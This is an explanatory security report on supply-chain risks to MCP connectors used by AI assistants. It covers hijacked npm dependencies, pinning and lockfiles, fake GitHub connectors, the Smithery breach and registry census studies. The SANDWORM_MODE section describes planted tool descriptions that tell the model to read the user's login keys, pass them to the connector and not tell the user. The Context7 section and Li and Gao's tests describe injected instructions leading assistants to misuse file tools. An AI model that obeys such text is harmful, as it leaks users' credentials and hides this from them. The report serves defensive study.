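Attackers could also reach connectors through packages besides axios. Pico mapped the packages that the official MCP software kit for JavaScript uses directly, and the packages that those use. Of the 21 packages on the map, Pico rated 11 "critical" and gave another four a milder warning. It did not flag the kit itself.

| What the flagged packages do | Package | Weekly downloads |
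|---|---|---|
| Handle logins | jose | 62 million |
| | pkce-challenge | 25 million |
| Start other programs | cross-spawn | 161 million |
| | path-key | 176 million |
| | shebang-command | 145 million |
| Check and describe data | zod | 145 million |
| | zod-to-json-schema | 37 million |
| | json-schema-typed | 21 million |
| Handle web traffic | hono | 34 million |
| | @hono/node-server | 28 million |
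| | eventsource-parser | 30 million |

For example, the kit uses cross-spawn, which starts other programs, and cross-spawn uses path-key and shebang-command. A connector author who installs the kit may never have heard of the last two, but a malicious version of either could reach the author's users.

Pico flags packages with one maintainer and more than 10 million downloads a week, which describes all 11 packages in the table. A high download count makes an account more attractive to attackers but no easier to steal. The rule would have missed axios, which had several maintainers. It would also miss a little-used package with one maintainer, although a malicious version could do just as much harm to each person who installed it.

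The total of 21 looks too low for a complete two-level map, because the kit also uses Express, a popular web server framework with more than 20 direct dependencies of its own. The map seems to omit most of them, so 11 is better read as a minimum.

Pico worries most about jose, because a malicious version could make a remote connector accept forged login tokens. That is a fair concern for companies that run remote connectors, but on a user's own machine, the package's purpose matters less. Plain-crypto-js did nothing useful, yet it infected computers as soon as npm ran its install script.

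Stacklok notes that packages hijacked in September 2025, including "debug" and "chalk", were indirect dependencies of the kit, so any connector built with it was potentially exposed. The malicious code mainly tried to steal cryptocurrency, and npm removed it quickly. Among other measures, Stacklok advised users to pin their connectors to exact versions, but this would not have pinned the version of "debug" those connectors depended on.

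### Why a pinned connector can still change

A pin fixes only the connector's own version, so npm still chooses each dependency at installation from the range the author allows. The author may well have a lockfile, but it usually protects only the author, because npm leaves the ordinary lockfile, package-lock.json, out of published packages. npm has long let authors publish a second kind of lockfile, npm-shrinkwrap.json, which it follows on the user's machine, so Nassri isn't quite right to say that authors have no way to fix all the versions their users receive. Few packages include this file, though, and other package managers may ignore it.

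A bundled build also avoids the problem, because the author copies the code of all the dependencies into the connector's files before publishing and npm has nothing further to download. Bundling tools normally include only code that the program uses, so a bundle built during the axios hijack would probably have left out plain-crypto-js. Installing the dependencies would still have infected the author's computer, and the attacker could then have stolen the author's npm login. Bundles also make it harder for users to see which libraries they are running, and a fix to any of those libraries reaches users only when the connector's author publishes a new bundle.

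The table shows what a first-time user would have received during the hijack from a connector that asked for axios "^1.13.6".

| Installation | Connector version | Axios version |
|---|---|---|
| npx with no version | Newest | Malicious 1.14.1 |
| npx with an exact version | Fixed | Malicious 1.14.1 |
| Separate folder with a lockfile from the week before | Fixed | Older, clean version |
| Bundled build from the week before | Fixed until the next release | Older, clean version |

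The third row works only if the user installs with "npm ci", which follows the lockfile exactly and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project. Nassri recommends this arrangement for connectors and suggests starting them through npx with options that prevent downloads. The article's sample configuration relies on the host to replace "$HOME" with the user's home folder, which many hosts won't do. It is simpler to give the host the full path of the installed program.

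### Corelight's test

In November 2026, the network security company Corelight published a test that measured how much a pinned connector changes in ordinary use. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes what Corelight researcher James Lagermann found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The AI assistants there started Python connectors through uvx, and every configuration entry specified an exact release or source code commit. In one week, the connectors made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

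One of these connectors ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 installed packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library, the login token library and the official MCP SDK. The connector's published source code included a lockfile with checksums, but uvx did not use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the installation, it read the looser list of dependencies and chose new versions from PyPI.

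The assistant started one connector 162 times in a week, usually from the cache without a rebuild. But the cache eventually held 19 builds of the same release, or about one every 44 hours. If a hijacked dependency were available for three hours at a random time, the chance of a rebuild during those hours would be about 7% (3 ÷ 44). If every launch had caused a rebuild, the connector would almost certainly have picked up the malicious version during a working day, since 162 launches a week is about one an hour.

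Corelight also reviewed the recommended installation instructions for 35 connectors from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, following the instructions would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or container image build. The published total doesn't separate these cases, although their levels of risk are quite different. A connector that fetches new code at every launch may change several times a day, while one that does so at installation stays the same until somebody reinstalls it. The sample also isn't random, so the two-thirds share may not hold for connectors in general. Lagermann said that every administrator he had spoken to was using at least one such connector, but this is even weaker evidence because it isn't clear how many he had spoken to.

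The team then froze five connectors by installing each one once from a lockfile with checksums, turning off update checks and having the assistant start the installed program directly. Over two weeks the assistant started them 457 times, and the list of installed packages never changed. This is good evidence that freezing works, though two weeks is a short test.

Freezing also keeps old flaws in place. When Corelight froze one connector, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have chosen that day, and some of them affected security. Lagermann says he has the connectors he maintains checked every night for known flaws and updates them the next morning if any are found. A company with a security team can do this, but someone who installed a connector to organize their notes probably won't, and for them a frozen copy may become more dangerous than an automatic update.

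A delay on new releases is easier to maintain. Some package managers can refuse any version younger than a chosen age, and a limit of one day would have blocked both malicious versions of axios and the package they installed. OpenAI named the lack of such a limit as one cause of its own incident. After a later attack, it wrote in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that it had sped up introducing one. The delay also holds back urgent fixes, and it protects users only if someone else discovers the malicious code before the delay ends. In the axios case, outsiders noticed it within about two hours.

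Publishers can also distribute connectors as container images. The publisher installs the connector and its dependencies once, and everyone who uses the image gets the same files. Docker pins each connector in its catalog to a reviewed version of the source code, and proposed updates go through an AI review and a human decision. A container also limits which files a malicious dependency can reach on the user's machine, but it can't hide the connector's key from that dependency, because the connector needs the key to work. If the publisher builds the image while a hijacked package is available, every user of the image gets the hijacked package.

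### SANDWORM_MODE: a connector the user never chose

All these measures depend on the user choosing to install the connector. In mid-February 2026, researchers described a campaign in which malicious npm packages installed a connector without the user's permission. They named it SANDWORM_MODE after a setting in its code. Field Effect, a security company, counts at least 19 packages with names resembling those of popular tools, including Claude Code. One was "suport-color", which imitates the widely used "supports-color".

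In *SANDWORM_MODE*, Raj (2026) analyzed that package step by step for the security company Endor Labs. Once a program loaded it, the malware searched for npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, and passwords in environment variables (settings that programs pass to each other). It also queried a password manager's command-line tool if the tool was already unlocked. With a stolen npm token, it could publish infected updates to the victim's packages. After the first victim mistyped a package name, others could be infected by a genuine package from its usual maintainer, much as axios users were.

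The malware also wrote a small connector into a hidden folder in the user's home directory and looked for the configuration files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. It added an entry for its connector to each file it found, alongside the entries the user had chosen. A host that reads the file at start-up has no obvious way to check who wrote each entry.

The planted connector's tool descriptions contained instructions for the model to read the user's login keys for servers and cloud accounts, pass the contents to the connector as "context", and not mention this to the user. The instructions described this as preparation the tool needed to work. Whether a model would follow them depends on the model and on which files the host lets it read, and none of these analyses gives a success rate.

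It is also unclear whether the attackers ever received anything this way. SC Media, citing the security company Socket, reports that the malware later sent out the collected details with its other stolen data. Raj found that the connector saved them to a file on the victim's disk, but found no code that read the file or sent it anywhere. The feature may have been unfinished, or the attackers may have planned to collect the file later. The malware was still harmful because other parts of it stole passwords and tokens directly and had working code to send them.

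The malware could already read the user's files, but planting a connector in the AI assistant gave the attackers further advantages. The connector stays after the first theft and can collect keys that the user creates later. Coding assistants also read files and start programs all day, so security software has trouble picking out a harmful request. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes the company's attempt to detect the campaign. Its engineers examined 14 of the malware's behaviors and could get some signal from nine, but only two were distinctive enough to justify an alert to customers. CrowdStrike also found that, on developers' machines, the malware waited 48 to 96 hours before it started spreading and planted the connector. By then, a developer might not link a new configuration entry to a package installed days earlier.

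Checking maintainers, download counts or provenance would not have kept this connector out, because the user never looked it up. Pinning or locking the user's chosen connectors would not have affected the extra entry either. The better chance to stop the attack came earlier, when the developer installed the misspelled package. Endor Labs says its scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication, which would have helped anyone whose tools checked such warnings before installing.

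npm has removed the known packages, but that does not clean up computers that already ran them. The entry in the host's configuration stays until someone deletes it. The malware also changed Git, the program that developers use to track their code, so that new projects on the same machine would try to install the malicious package again. Anyone who installed one of these packages needs to check both places, and should replace their stolen tokens from a clean machine.

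## Directories and hosting services: fake connectors and the Smithery breach

Unlike the victims of SANDWORM_MODE, most users choose their own connectors, many from a directory or a GitHub search. Some let a hosting service run the connector for them. Any of these can lead a user to a malicious connector, and a hosting service can also leak the keys that users give to genuine ones. Most directories check little of what they list, and in 2026 attackers got fake projects to the top of GitHub's search results. Researchers seem to have found the most serious known flaw at a hosting service, Smithery's in June 2025, before any attacker used it.

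### OX Security's test of 11 directories

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that nine of 11 directories had accepted a test connector it submitted. The connector, which OX calls a "malicious trial balloon", was a harmless stand-in for malware. The report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, is mainly about a dispute with Anthropic over how the protocol starts local programs.

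Acceptance meant that the connector was listed where users could find it. According to a second summary, OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, the nine directories did no review, and only GitHub's managed directory blocked the submission. That leaves one of the 11 directories unexplained. Its operators may never have replied, or it may not take submissions from strangers.

GitHub's directory is also very small. UpGuard, a security-risk assessment company, reports about 57 connectors there, all official, and more than 3,500 on Smithery, 92% of them unverified. GitHub may therefore have turned OX away because it was not an official publisher, without looking at the code. A rule like that keeps out impostors, which is why OX recommends GitHub's list. But the list probably lacks connectors for little-known software, such as a niche invoicing program.

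The test does not show whether anyone installed the connector or how long the nine listings stayed up. It also can't show how well the directories detect real malware, since a scanner would have had nothing to report in a harmless program.

Some retellings claim much more than the test showed. SoftwareSeni, a software company, writes that nine of 11 major registries "contained poisoned or malicious entries", which implies that OX searched them and found malware. The test establishes no bad entry in any of them except OX's own. The mistake is easy to make because OX wrote that it had "poisoned" the nine.

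### Dead links and abandoned names

A year earlier, Li and Gao had examined how directories handle the entries they accept. Most of their 67,057 entries came from mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, four directories that work as indexes. Each listing gives a name, a description and a link, and 99% of the links lead to GitHub.

Nobody seemed to be checking those links regularly. Li and Gao found 1,379 that no longer worked. On MCP Store, 4.25% of listings led to an empty repository and about 10% to one without a README, the file that normally explains how to install a project. A dead link may have worked when someone submitted it, so it is better evidence of poor upkeep than of poor vetting, but an empty repository is less easily explained that way.

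Dead links are also a security risk, because GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker could register the account name and create a repository with the same name as the old one. The directory would then send visitors to the attacker's code under the original developer's name. Li and Gao counted 212 listings whose account no longer existed.

Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. When a developer changes an account name, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but anyone can then register the old name. If someone does so and recreates the repository, the forwarding stops. Li and Gao found 304 listings vulnerable to this kind of takeover. For 139 of them, the directory also listed the new address, so users saw two listings for what looked like the same connector and could easily choose the one an attacker could take over.

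| Directory | Listings with a deleted account | Listings with a renamed account | Connectors flagged as vulnerable | Share of connectors examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 111 | 98 | 377 | 4.4% |
| MCP Market | 95 | 50 | 148 | 2.4% |
| MCP Store | 5 | 155 | 151 | 1.2% |
| Pulse MCP | 1 | 1 | 157 | 4.2% |

Li and Gao identified opportunities for takeover rather than actual attacks, and they did not register any of the names. They treated a name as free if GitHub reported no such account, so they probably counted some deleted accounts that were still within the 90-day wait. People who install a connector from npm would also not be exposed to this kind of takeover, because controlling a GitHub name does not give someone the right to publish the npm package.

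Li and Gao found that mcp.so gave attackers a more direct route to a genuine connector. The site displays sample configurations written by developers. It offered a template with a space for a GitHub token, and some developers filled in their own. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens in 5,659 configurations, five of which still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could probably have changed the developer's public code. Li and Gao reported the leak to mcp.so and got no answer, but when they collected the data again, they found only one token, which had expired.

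Imitating a name takes even less effort. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp", which shows how little users can learn from a name about who is behind a package. According to UpGuard, an attacker can also register "hubspot" next to the real "HubSpot" where names are case-sensitive. The Official MCP Registry's naming rules are meant to make such imitation harder, but they don't apply to other directories.

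### The 833 vulnerable connectors

Li and Gao also wrote MCPInspect, a program that checks connectors for flaws before anyone installs them. It finds the tools in a connector's code and uses the scanner Semgrep to look for dangerous operations, such as running text as a command. It flagged 833 connectors in the four directories as vulnerable. The flaws are developers' mistakes rather than malicious code, but an attacker might exploit them by controlling what the model sends to a tool.

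The 833 flagged connectors are about 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 from which the program extracted tools. Dividing by all 67,057 connectors gives 1.2%, which is too low because it includes connectors whose tools were not extracted. The 833 is a sum over four directories whose listings partly overlap, so a connector in two of them could count twice. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged connectors from mcp.so by hand and found four false alarms. If the same error rate held everywhere, about 750 of the 833 flags would be correct.

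However, MCPInspect reads only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it misses tools that a program adds while running. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* gives a separate, somewhat higher estimate of 600 to 1,650 exploitable repositories among more than 19,000, or 3.1% to 8.6%. Only 4.1% of the candidate flaws that Trend Micro found with AI turned out to be exploitable, so raw counts of AI-detected flaws are unreliable.

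Li and Gao suggest that MCP Store's low rate reflects better vetting. Their other results make this less convincing, because MCP Store also had by far the most empty repositories and missing instructions. A directory full of tiny or unfinished projects might have a low rate simply because it contains less code to get wrong.

MCPInspect's search for hostile tool descriptions flagged only 18 connectors, most of them demonstrations that researchers had published to teach people about such attacks. This does not support the idea that directories were full of malware in mid-2025, but a search for suspicious phrases would not have found a backdoor in ordinary code like the one in postmark-mcp.

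### The false Oura connector

Real attackers have since put much more work into looking trustworthy than OX did. In February 2026, researchers described a copy of a connector for Oura, which makes health-tracking rings. The copy delivered StealC, a commercial program that steals passwords and other data. The attack is named after SmartLoader, the malware that installed StealC.

The attackers started with a copy of a genuine open-source connector, so their project looked useful and complete. The package details still named the original author, but the copy belonged to a recently created GitHub account, and the original author was missing from the project's list of contributors. That absence was the best warning sign. Many honest copies also have a different owner, but they usually keep the project's history, including the original author's contributions.

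The malicious code was in the release archive, a ready-made download, not in the source code on the project's page. A cautious user could have read every line of the source on GitHub, found nothing wrong, and then downloaded the malware. The malware could do nothing until somebody ran it, but the user had no reason to expect the download to differ from the source. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), which compares the case with a later campaign, does not give the number of victims.

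### Fake cryptocurrency connectors on GitHub

The later campaign became public in late November 2026, when the security company Apiiro described two connectors for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Traders on both exchanges collect points that may earn them free tokens. The connectors' stated purpose was to check a user's trading volume, points and eligibility for the tokens, small jobs that people like to give an assistant.

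The operation, which Apiiro calls MIOU, did not depend on a directory or a package registry, because developers could find its repositories through GitHub's own search. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. The projects looked popular and busy, but Apiiro judged that 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on them were part of a batch of fake accounts. A bot had written all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded code changes.

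A user had to copy the repository from GitHub and add the connector to a host such as Claude or Cursor. The malicious code ran as soon as the host started the connector. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the connector fetched its hidden payload about 18 seconds after it first started, before the model had called any tool. The attack did not exploit a flaw in the host or try to mislead the model.

One part of the malware stole data. Another replaced cryptocurrency addresses copied to the clipboard with one of 23 belonging to the attackers, so a user who pasted an address without checking it could send them money. According to The Hacker News, those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, with the first payments in February. Three other wallets were emptied within minutes of receiving just enough money to cover transaction fees, which suggests that the attackers had the keys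 to them.

Apiiro published no victim count, and the $49,900 is only a rough guide to the damage because it measures what the wallets received rather than what victims lost. Apiiro linked the operation to an earlier campaign that installed the same data-stealing program by other means, so some of the money may have come from people who had never used a connector.

Many of the usual defenses don't apply to code copied straight from GitHub. The code never went through npm or PyPI, so there was no package to remove, and neither scanning new packages nor blocking very new ones would have helped. Apiiro has published detection rules for Windows machines, but these help mainly after the malware has run. For users choosing a connector, a link from the exchange's own website would have been far better evidence that it was genuine than a place at the top of the search results.

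### How researchers broke into Smithery

Smithery lists connectors and also runs them on its own service, so users don't need to run a stranger's code themselves. A developer submits a GitHub repository, Smithery packages the code as a container image, and users reach the connector over the web. In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found a way to take control of nearly everything Smithery hosted.

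Each submission included a setting that specified the folder to package, and the breach was possible because Smithery did not check that this folder belonged to the submission. GitGuardian submitted a connector with the setting pointed at a folder outside the submission, and Smithery's build machine packaged some of its own private files, including one that contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery ran the connectors.

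The build machine needed this token to store finished images, but the token also gave control over the running machines, so the leaked file exposed those too. GitGuardian says that Fly.io uses the same kind of credential for both purposes, so it was easy to give the build machine more access than it needed. The token gave access to an account with 3,243 applications. Most were hosted connectors, and some were parts of Smithery's own service.

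GitGuardian confirmed that it could run commands on these machines. It then recorded the traffic reaching one connector and found an API key for the search company Brave in a request. An attacker could have done the same across the platform and collected keys to hundreds of outside services. The attacker could also have inserted instructions for users' assistants into the connectors' responses.

The figure of 3,000 exposed connectors, often cited in news stories, is accurate, but it doesn't mean that GitGuardian found 3,000 stored passwords. An attacker using the method GitGuardian demonstrated would have had to wait for users to send their keys, so a popular connector might have yielded a great many in an hour and an unused one none.

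GitGuardian had a complete demonstration of the flaw on June 13 and reported it to Smithery that day. Smithery acknowledged the report at once, released a partial fix and replaced the token on June 14, and finished the repair on June 15. The flaw became public four months later, on October 15, when GitGuardian published its findings and SC Media reported them in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*.

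GitGuardian says there was no evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't say who looked for it or how far back the records went. That matters because replacing Smithery's token would not have cancelled any keys an intruder had already copied. GitGuardian notes that most connectors use ordinary API keys, which work until somebody replaces them. A user who had used a hosted connector before June 15 and heard about the flaw in October had good reason to replace the key, even without any sign of theft.

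### Context7 and text from strangers

A trusted service can also cause harm by passing on other people's text. Context7, run by the software company Upstash, gives coding assistants current documentation for programming libraries. It had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*.

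Context7 let library maintainers add instructions for AI assistants, for example to avoid an outdated function. In March 2026, Noma Labs disclosed that Context7 passed these instructions on without filtering out harmful ones. An attacker could add hostile instructions to a library's entry, and a developer's assistant that looked up the library would receive them through a connector its user had good reason to trust.

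According to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, such instructions could make an assistant delete files, or read passwords from a project's settings files and send them to the attacker. Noma reported a flaw but no actual theft, and an attack would have worked only if the model followed the instructions and the host let it act.

Li and Gao's experiments suggest that models often followed such instructions in 2025. They built a connector that returned a false error message with a request for extra information, and tested it with four host applications and three models. In every combination tested, the message led the assistant to misuse the host's own tools, such as its file reader, in at least four of five attempts. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind the current ones, so the rates may be quite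 different today.

Infosecurity Magazine calls the Context7 flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck's score counts no damage to Context7 itself but high damage to the systems connected to it, which matters more to a developer whose assistant can read passwords.

VulnCheck lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected. Neither pinning an earlier version nor using a lockfile would have helped, because a documentation connector is meant to fetch new text and a lockfile doesn't record what that text should contain. Someone has to filter the text before it reaches the model, or the host has to restrict what the model can do after reading it.

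### What a shared host changes

A host can fix a flaw for all its users at once. Smithery fixed its flaw in two days, and its users did not have to update anything. By contrast, Anthropic's fix for its Postgres connector never reached npm users. A host can also disable a malicious connector for everyone, including existing users.

But a host can also fail for everyone at once. Suppose that 3,000 connectors run separately and that an attacker has an illustrative 1% chance of breaking into each one in a given year. On average, attackers would break into 30 a year. If all 3,000 run on one host, and the host also has a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes everything, the average from that cause is still 30 a year, but it comes from a single event that exposes all 3,000 connectors about once every 100 years on average.

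Hosting adds risk even for a user who doesn't care whether other people's connectors fail at the same time. The user now depends on the host as well as the connector's author, who can still make mistakes or turn dishonest. The two risks add up, as they do for a package with two maintainers who can each publish alone.

A good host may do much better than 1%, since it can pay for security staff that a lone developer can't. It is also a far more attractive target, because an attacker might steal the keys of thousands of customers from a shared host with the same work it takes to steal one developer's keys.

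Hosting reduces the harm a bad connector can do to a user's computer. The fake exchange connectors could install malware because they ran on the user's machine. On a remote host, the same code would not have reached the user's clipboard. A shared host is therefore probably safer for a connector that comes from an unknown author and needs no password, such as one that looks up train times.

A third-party hosting service is harder to justify for a connector that needs access to company email or a customer database. The better choice is usually a remote connector run by the company that already holds the data. A break-in at Sentry's own connector, for example, would mainly expose Sentry accounts, whereas Smithery held its customers' keys to hundreds of unrelated services.

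Where no such connector exists, users can at least limit the access they give. GitGuardian recommends OAuth, which can restrict a connector to certain actions and make its access expire. OAuth would not have prevented the break-in at Smithery, and GitGuardian points out that attackers stole OAuth tokens in bulk from the sales software company Salesloft in 2025. But a thief can do much less with a token that only reads one calendar and expires after an hour than with a permanent key to the whole account.

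## The August 2026 census of the official MCP Registry

A directory can copy its listings from the official MCP Registry. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched this public index as a preview on September 8, 2025, and it was still in preview in November 2026. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded all 21,643 entries in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 connectors. After a correction for false alarms, about 7.6% had a weakness that Kraishan rates as high severity. Many entries also change over time, and users can't tell from the index whether a change is innocent or hostile.

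### What the index stores and checks

Each entry in the index gives a connector's name, a short description, the package or web address where users can find it, and the settings needed to start it, but the index holds no code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the index mainly serves directories, which can add their own reviews and ratings, and host applications should read those directories rather than the index.

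Every name starts with a prefix that the publisher must prove they control. Someone logged in to GitHub as "alice" can publish names such as "io.github.alice/weather-server". The owner of example.com can use the prefix "com.example" after placing a key in the domain's public records or in a file on its website. Only owners of a GitHub organization can now publish under its name. Ordinary members used to be able to as well, which could have let any member overwrite the organization's entries, according to the Model Context Protocol project.

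A second check connects the entry to its package. The connector's registry name must appear in an npm package's package.json file, a PyPI package's README, or a container image's label, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*. Only someone who can publish the package can add that name, so a stranger can't list another person's npm package as their own.

Both checks concern who published a connector, not whether it is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have passed them by listing the package under their own GitHub name. A careful user would at least have seen that the prefix didn't belong to Postmark.

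Remote connectors get only the first check. The index doesn't verify that a publisher controls the web address in an entry, and several publishers can list the same address. It also leaves security scanning to package registries and directories. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says the maintainers remove malware, spam and connectors that don't work, but not connectors with security flaws. It tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove an entry, they mark it as deleted, and each directory has to take down its own copy.

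### CVE-2026-45781: a check that the index skipped

In May 2026 the project disclosed a flaw in its check of container images. The index reads an image's label from the service that stores the image, such as Docker Hub, which limits anonymous requests. If the service refused a request because the index had exceeded the limit, the index accepted the entry without checking the label. This was intentional, to avoid blocking publishers at busy times, according to a code comment reproduced in GitHub's *MCP Registry* (2026). For every other package type, the index rejected an entry if it got an error.

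An attacker or ordinary traffic could use up the allowance. Once it ran out, an attacker could list someone else's image as the package behind their own connector, but could not change the image or publish under its owner's name. The maintainers therefore rated the flaw low, at 3.5 out of 10. The person who reported it preferred medium, because a well-known image could make a fake listing look genuine. The low rating seems fair, since anyone who installed the image would still have received its real owner's code. The reporter demonstrated the flaw only on a local copy of the software. OSV's *MCP Registry* (2026) lists version 1.7.9 as the fix.

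Another flaw disclosed that month was potentially worse because it bypassed the check on names. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), if a publisher logged in to a copy of the index software that an attacker controlled, the attacker could reuse the publisher's GitHub login token to publish under that publisher's name elsewhere.

### How Kraishan corrected for false alarms

Kraishan found a usable GitHub link for 17,190 of the 21,643 connectors. Of those links, 2,548 led to repositories that no longer existed, and a few hundred others yielded no code. The percentages below leave out every connector without code, so they may not hold for closed-source connectors.

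The scanner read up to 40 files from each repository and searched them for 31 text patterns, grouped into eight kinds of weakness. It didn't run any connectors. Text searches are fast, but they're often wrong because they don't analyze how a program uses the matching text. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, for a total of 414 hand labels. Only 56% of the 294 findings were correct.

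The most common weakness was unauthenticated network exposure. This covers code that accepts connections from other machines, turns off login, or lets any website send requests to the connector. The scanner flagged 1,373 connectors for it, or 9.57%. In the hand check, 30 of the 42 findings were real, a precision of 0.71. Multiplying the two gives the corrected share:

9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%

| Weakness | Flagged | Real in hand check | Corrected |
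|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without fixed versions | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked requests to other sites | 1.33% | 30 of 42 | 0.95% |
| Running input as a command | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of keys | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |
| Passing on a user's login token | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |

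Kraishan rates exposure, command injection and token passing as high-severity weaknesses. The scanner flagged 11.1% of connectors for at least one of the three. The corrected shares for the three weaknesses add up to 6.83 + 0.18 + 0.54 = 7.55%, which Kraishan reports as roughly 7.6%. Adding the shares works because few connectors had more than one kind of weakness.

This figure could still be very inaccurate. A sample of 42 is small, and the study's range for exposure alone runs from 5.4% to 7.9%. The correction also removes false alarms without adding the weaknesses that the scanner missed. Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem, a miss rate that Kraishan calls small. The scanner read 248,817 files, so if those 120 were typical, about 4,000 unflagged files would contain a real problem, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings the scanner produced. Both misses involved passing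 on a login token, for which the scanner had flagged only 98 connectors, so this weakness could be far more common than 0.54%, though two cases are too few to estimate how much more.

Even a real finding doesn't always mean that users are in danger. For example, a connector may accept outside connections only in an optional web mode that most users never turn on. The scan can't distinguish this from a connector that is always open to the internet.

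### No hidden instructions found

The scanner also checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions to the model, like those in the SANDWORM_MODE attack, and found none among 14,353 connectors. Kraishan calculates from this that the true share of connectors with such instructions is probably below 0.03%.

That limit is too low, because the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it read. Using 4,238 instead gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. The new limit covers only instructions that resemble published examples, and the scanner would miss disguised wording. Kraishan also couldn't measure the scanner's precision for this kind of attack, because there were no findings to check.

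The result still agrees with Li and Gao's search of four directories a year earlier, which found hardly any hidden instructions. Obvious ones seem to be rare in public listings, and the victims of SANDWORM_MODE did not get their connector from a public listing.

### How often entries change

Publishers can't edit a version once it is in the index, according to Model Context Protocol, so they have to add a new version to change anything, and the older ones stay visible. Kraishan used this history of 72,606 version records to compare successive versions of the 8,900 connectors that had more than one.

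Of these connectors, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses at some point. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the connector kept its name and identifiers while its description or destination changed. Most of these silent changes are less alarming than they sound, because Kraishan counts every edit to a description, even a corrected spelling mistake. Of the roughly 3,600 connectors with silent changes, 3,242, or about nine in ten, had edited their descriptions.

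The percentages also leave out connectors with only one version, which could not have changed between versions. The 51.1% figure represents 4,547 connectors, or 21% of the whole index.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports a similar figure using a different method. Bharti compared 120 snapshots of the same index over 89 days, from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Of the 18,748 connectors that appeared often enough to compare, 24.8% changed at least once. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Bharti counted a change to any field and Kraishan's records covered 11 months.

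Bharti also shows that an average rate of change can mislead. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change affected a randomly chosen connector, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%

The measured share was 11.9%. The most active 5% of connectors produced 61% of all changes. Descriptions changed even less often, in 3.3% of connectors within 30 days.

New connectors change most often. Kraishan found that, among connectors that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. That time is measured from when the publisher first lists the connector, not from when a user installs it, so the finding doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a user's review at installation typically describes a connector that has already changed that day. Many of these early changes are probably publishers fixing a new listing. In Bharti's data, the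 rate of change fell to between a third and a fifth of its initial level by a connector's tenth week.

Bharti, who runs the commercial scanner mcpindex.ai, recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and scanning the whole index regularly. The advice is reasonable and Bharti has published the data behind it, though a scanning company could profit from such advice. These descriptions are at most 100 characters long and are not the tool descriptions that a model reads. Neither study could track the tool descriptions over time because the index doesn't store them.

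### Why a migration looks like a takeover

The most important change for security was that 370 connectors moved a remote connection to a different network host while keeping their name. They make up 4.2% of connectors with several versions. The share must be higher among remote connectors alone, because many connectors with several versions had no web address to move. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious and thinks most were routine.

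If a developer moves a note-taking connector from a hosting service to their own domain, the new version in the registry has the same name and a different address. The entry changes in the same way if an attacker takes over the developer's GitHub account and publishes a version that points to the attacker's server. The login is valid in both cases, and the registry doesn't check who controls either address.

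The registry once required a connector's remote address to match its publisher's name, according to a November 2025 code change on GitHub that refers to the requirement's removal. That rule might have helped, since it would have made it hard for a thief to move a "com.example" connector away from example.com. But it would also have inconvenienced honest publishers who use an outside hosting company.

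After such a move, a client with the connector already installed reaches the new host only if it looks up the name again, so Kraishan's claim that installed clients would reach the new host without any notice does not hold for all of them. A client that saved the web address at installation keeps contacting the old one, which protects its user if the new entry is malicious. But if someone else later takes over the abandoned address, that user is at risk, and the index shows no change.

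Attackers may also be able to exploit deleted GitHub accounts. Strangers can register the old account names, and the index grants publishing rights by account name, so a new holder could probably publish new versions of the previous holder's connectors. Bharti found that 71.8% of names in the index depend on a GitHub account. During the 89 days, 764 names disappeared from the index and came back, nearly always with the same content, but Bharti could not see whether any had changed owners.

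Kraishan proposes that host applications ask for the user's consent again when a connector moves to a new network host. This would rarely interrupt users, since the census recorded 441 such moves in 37,160 version changes, or about 1.2%. A warning for every edited description would appear 11 times as often, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

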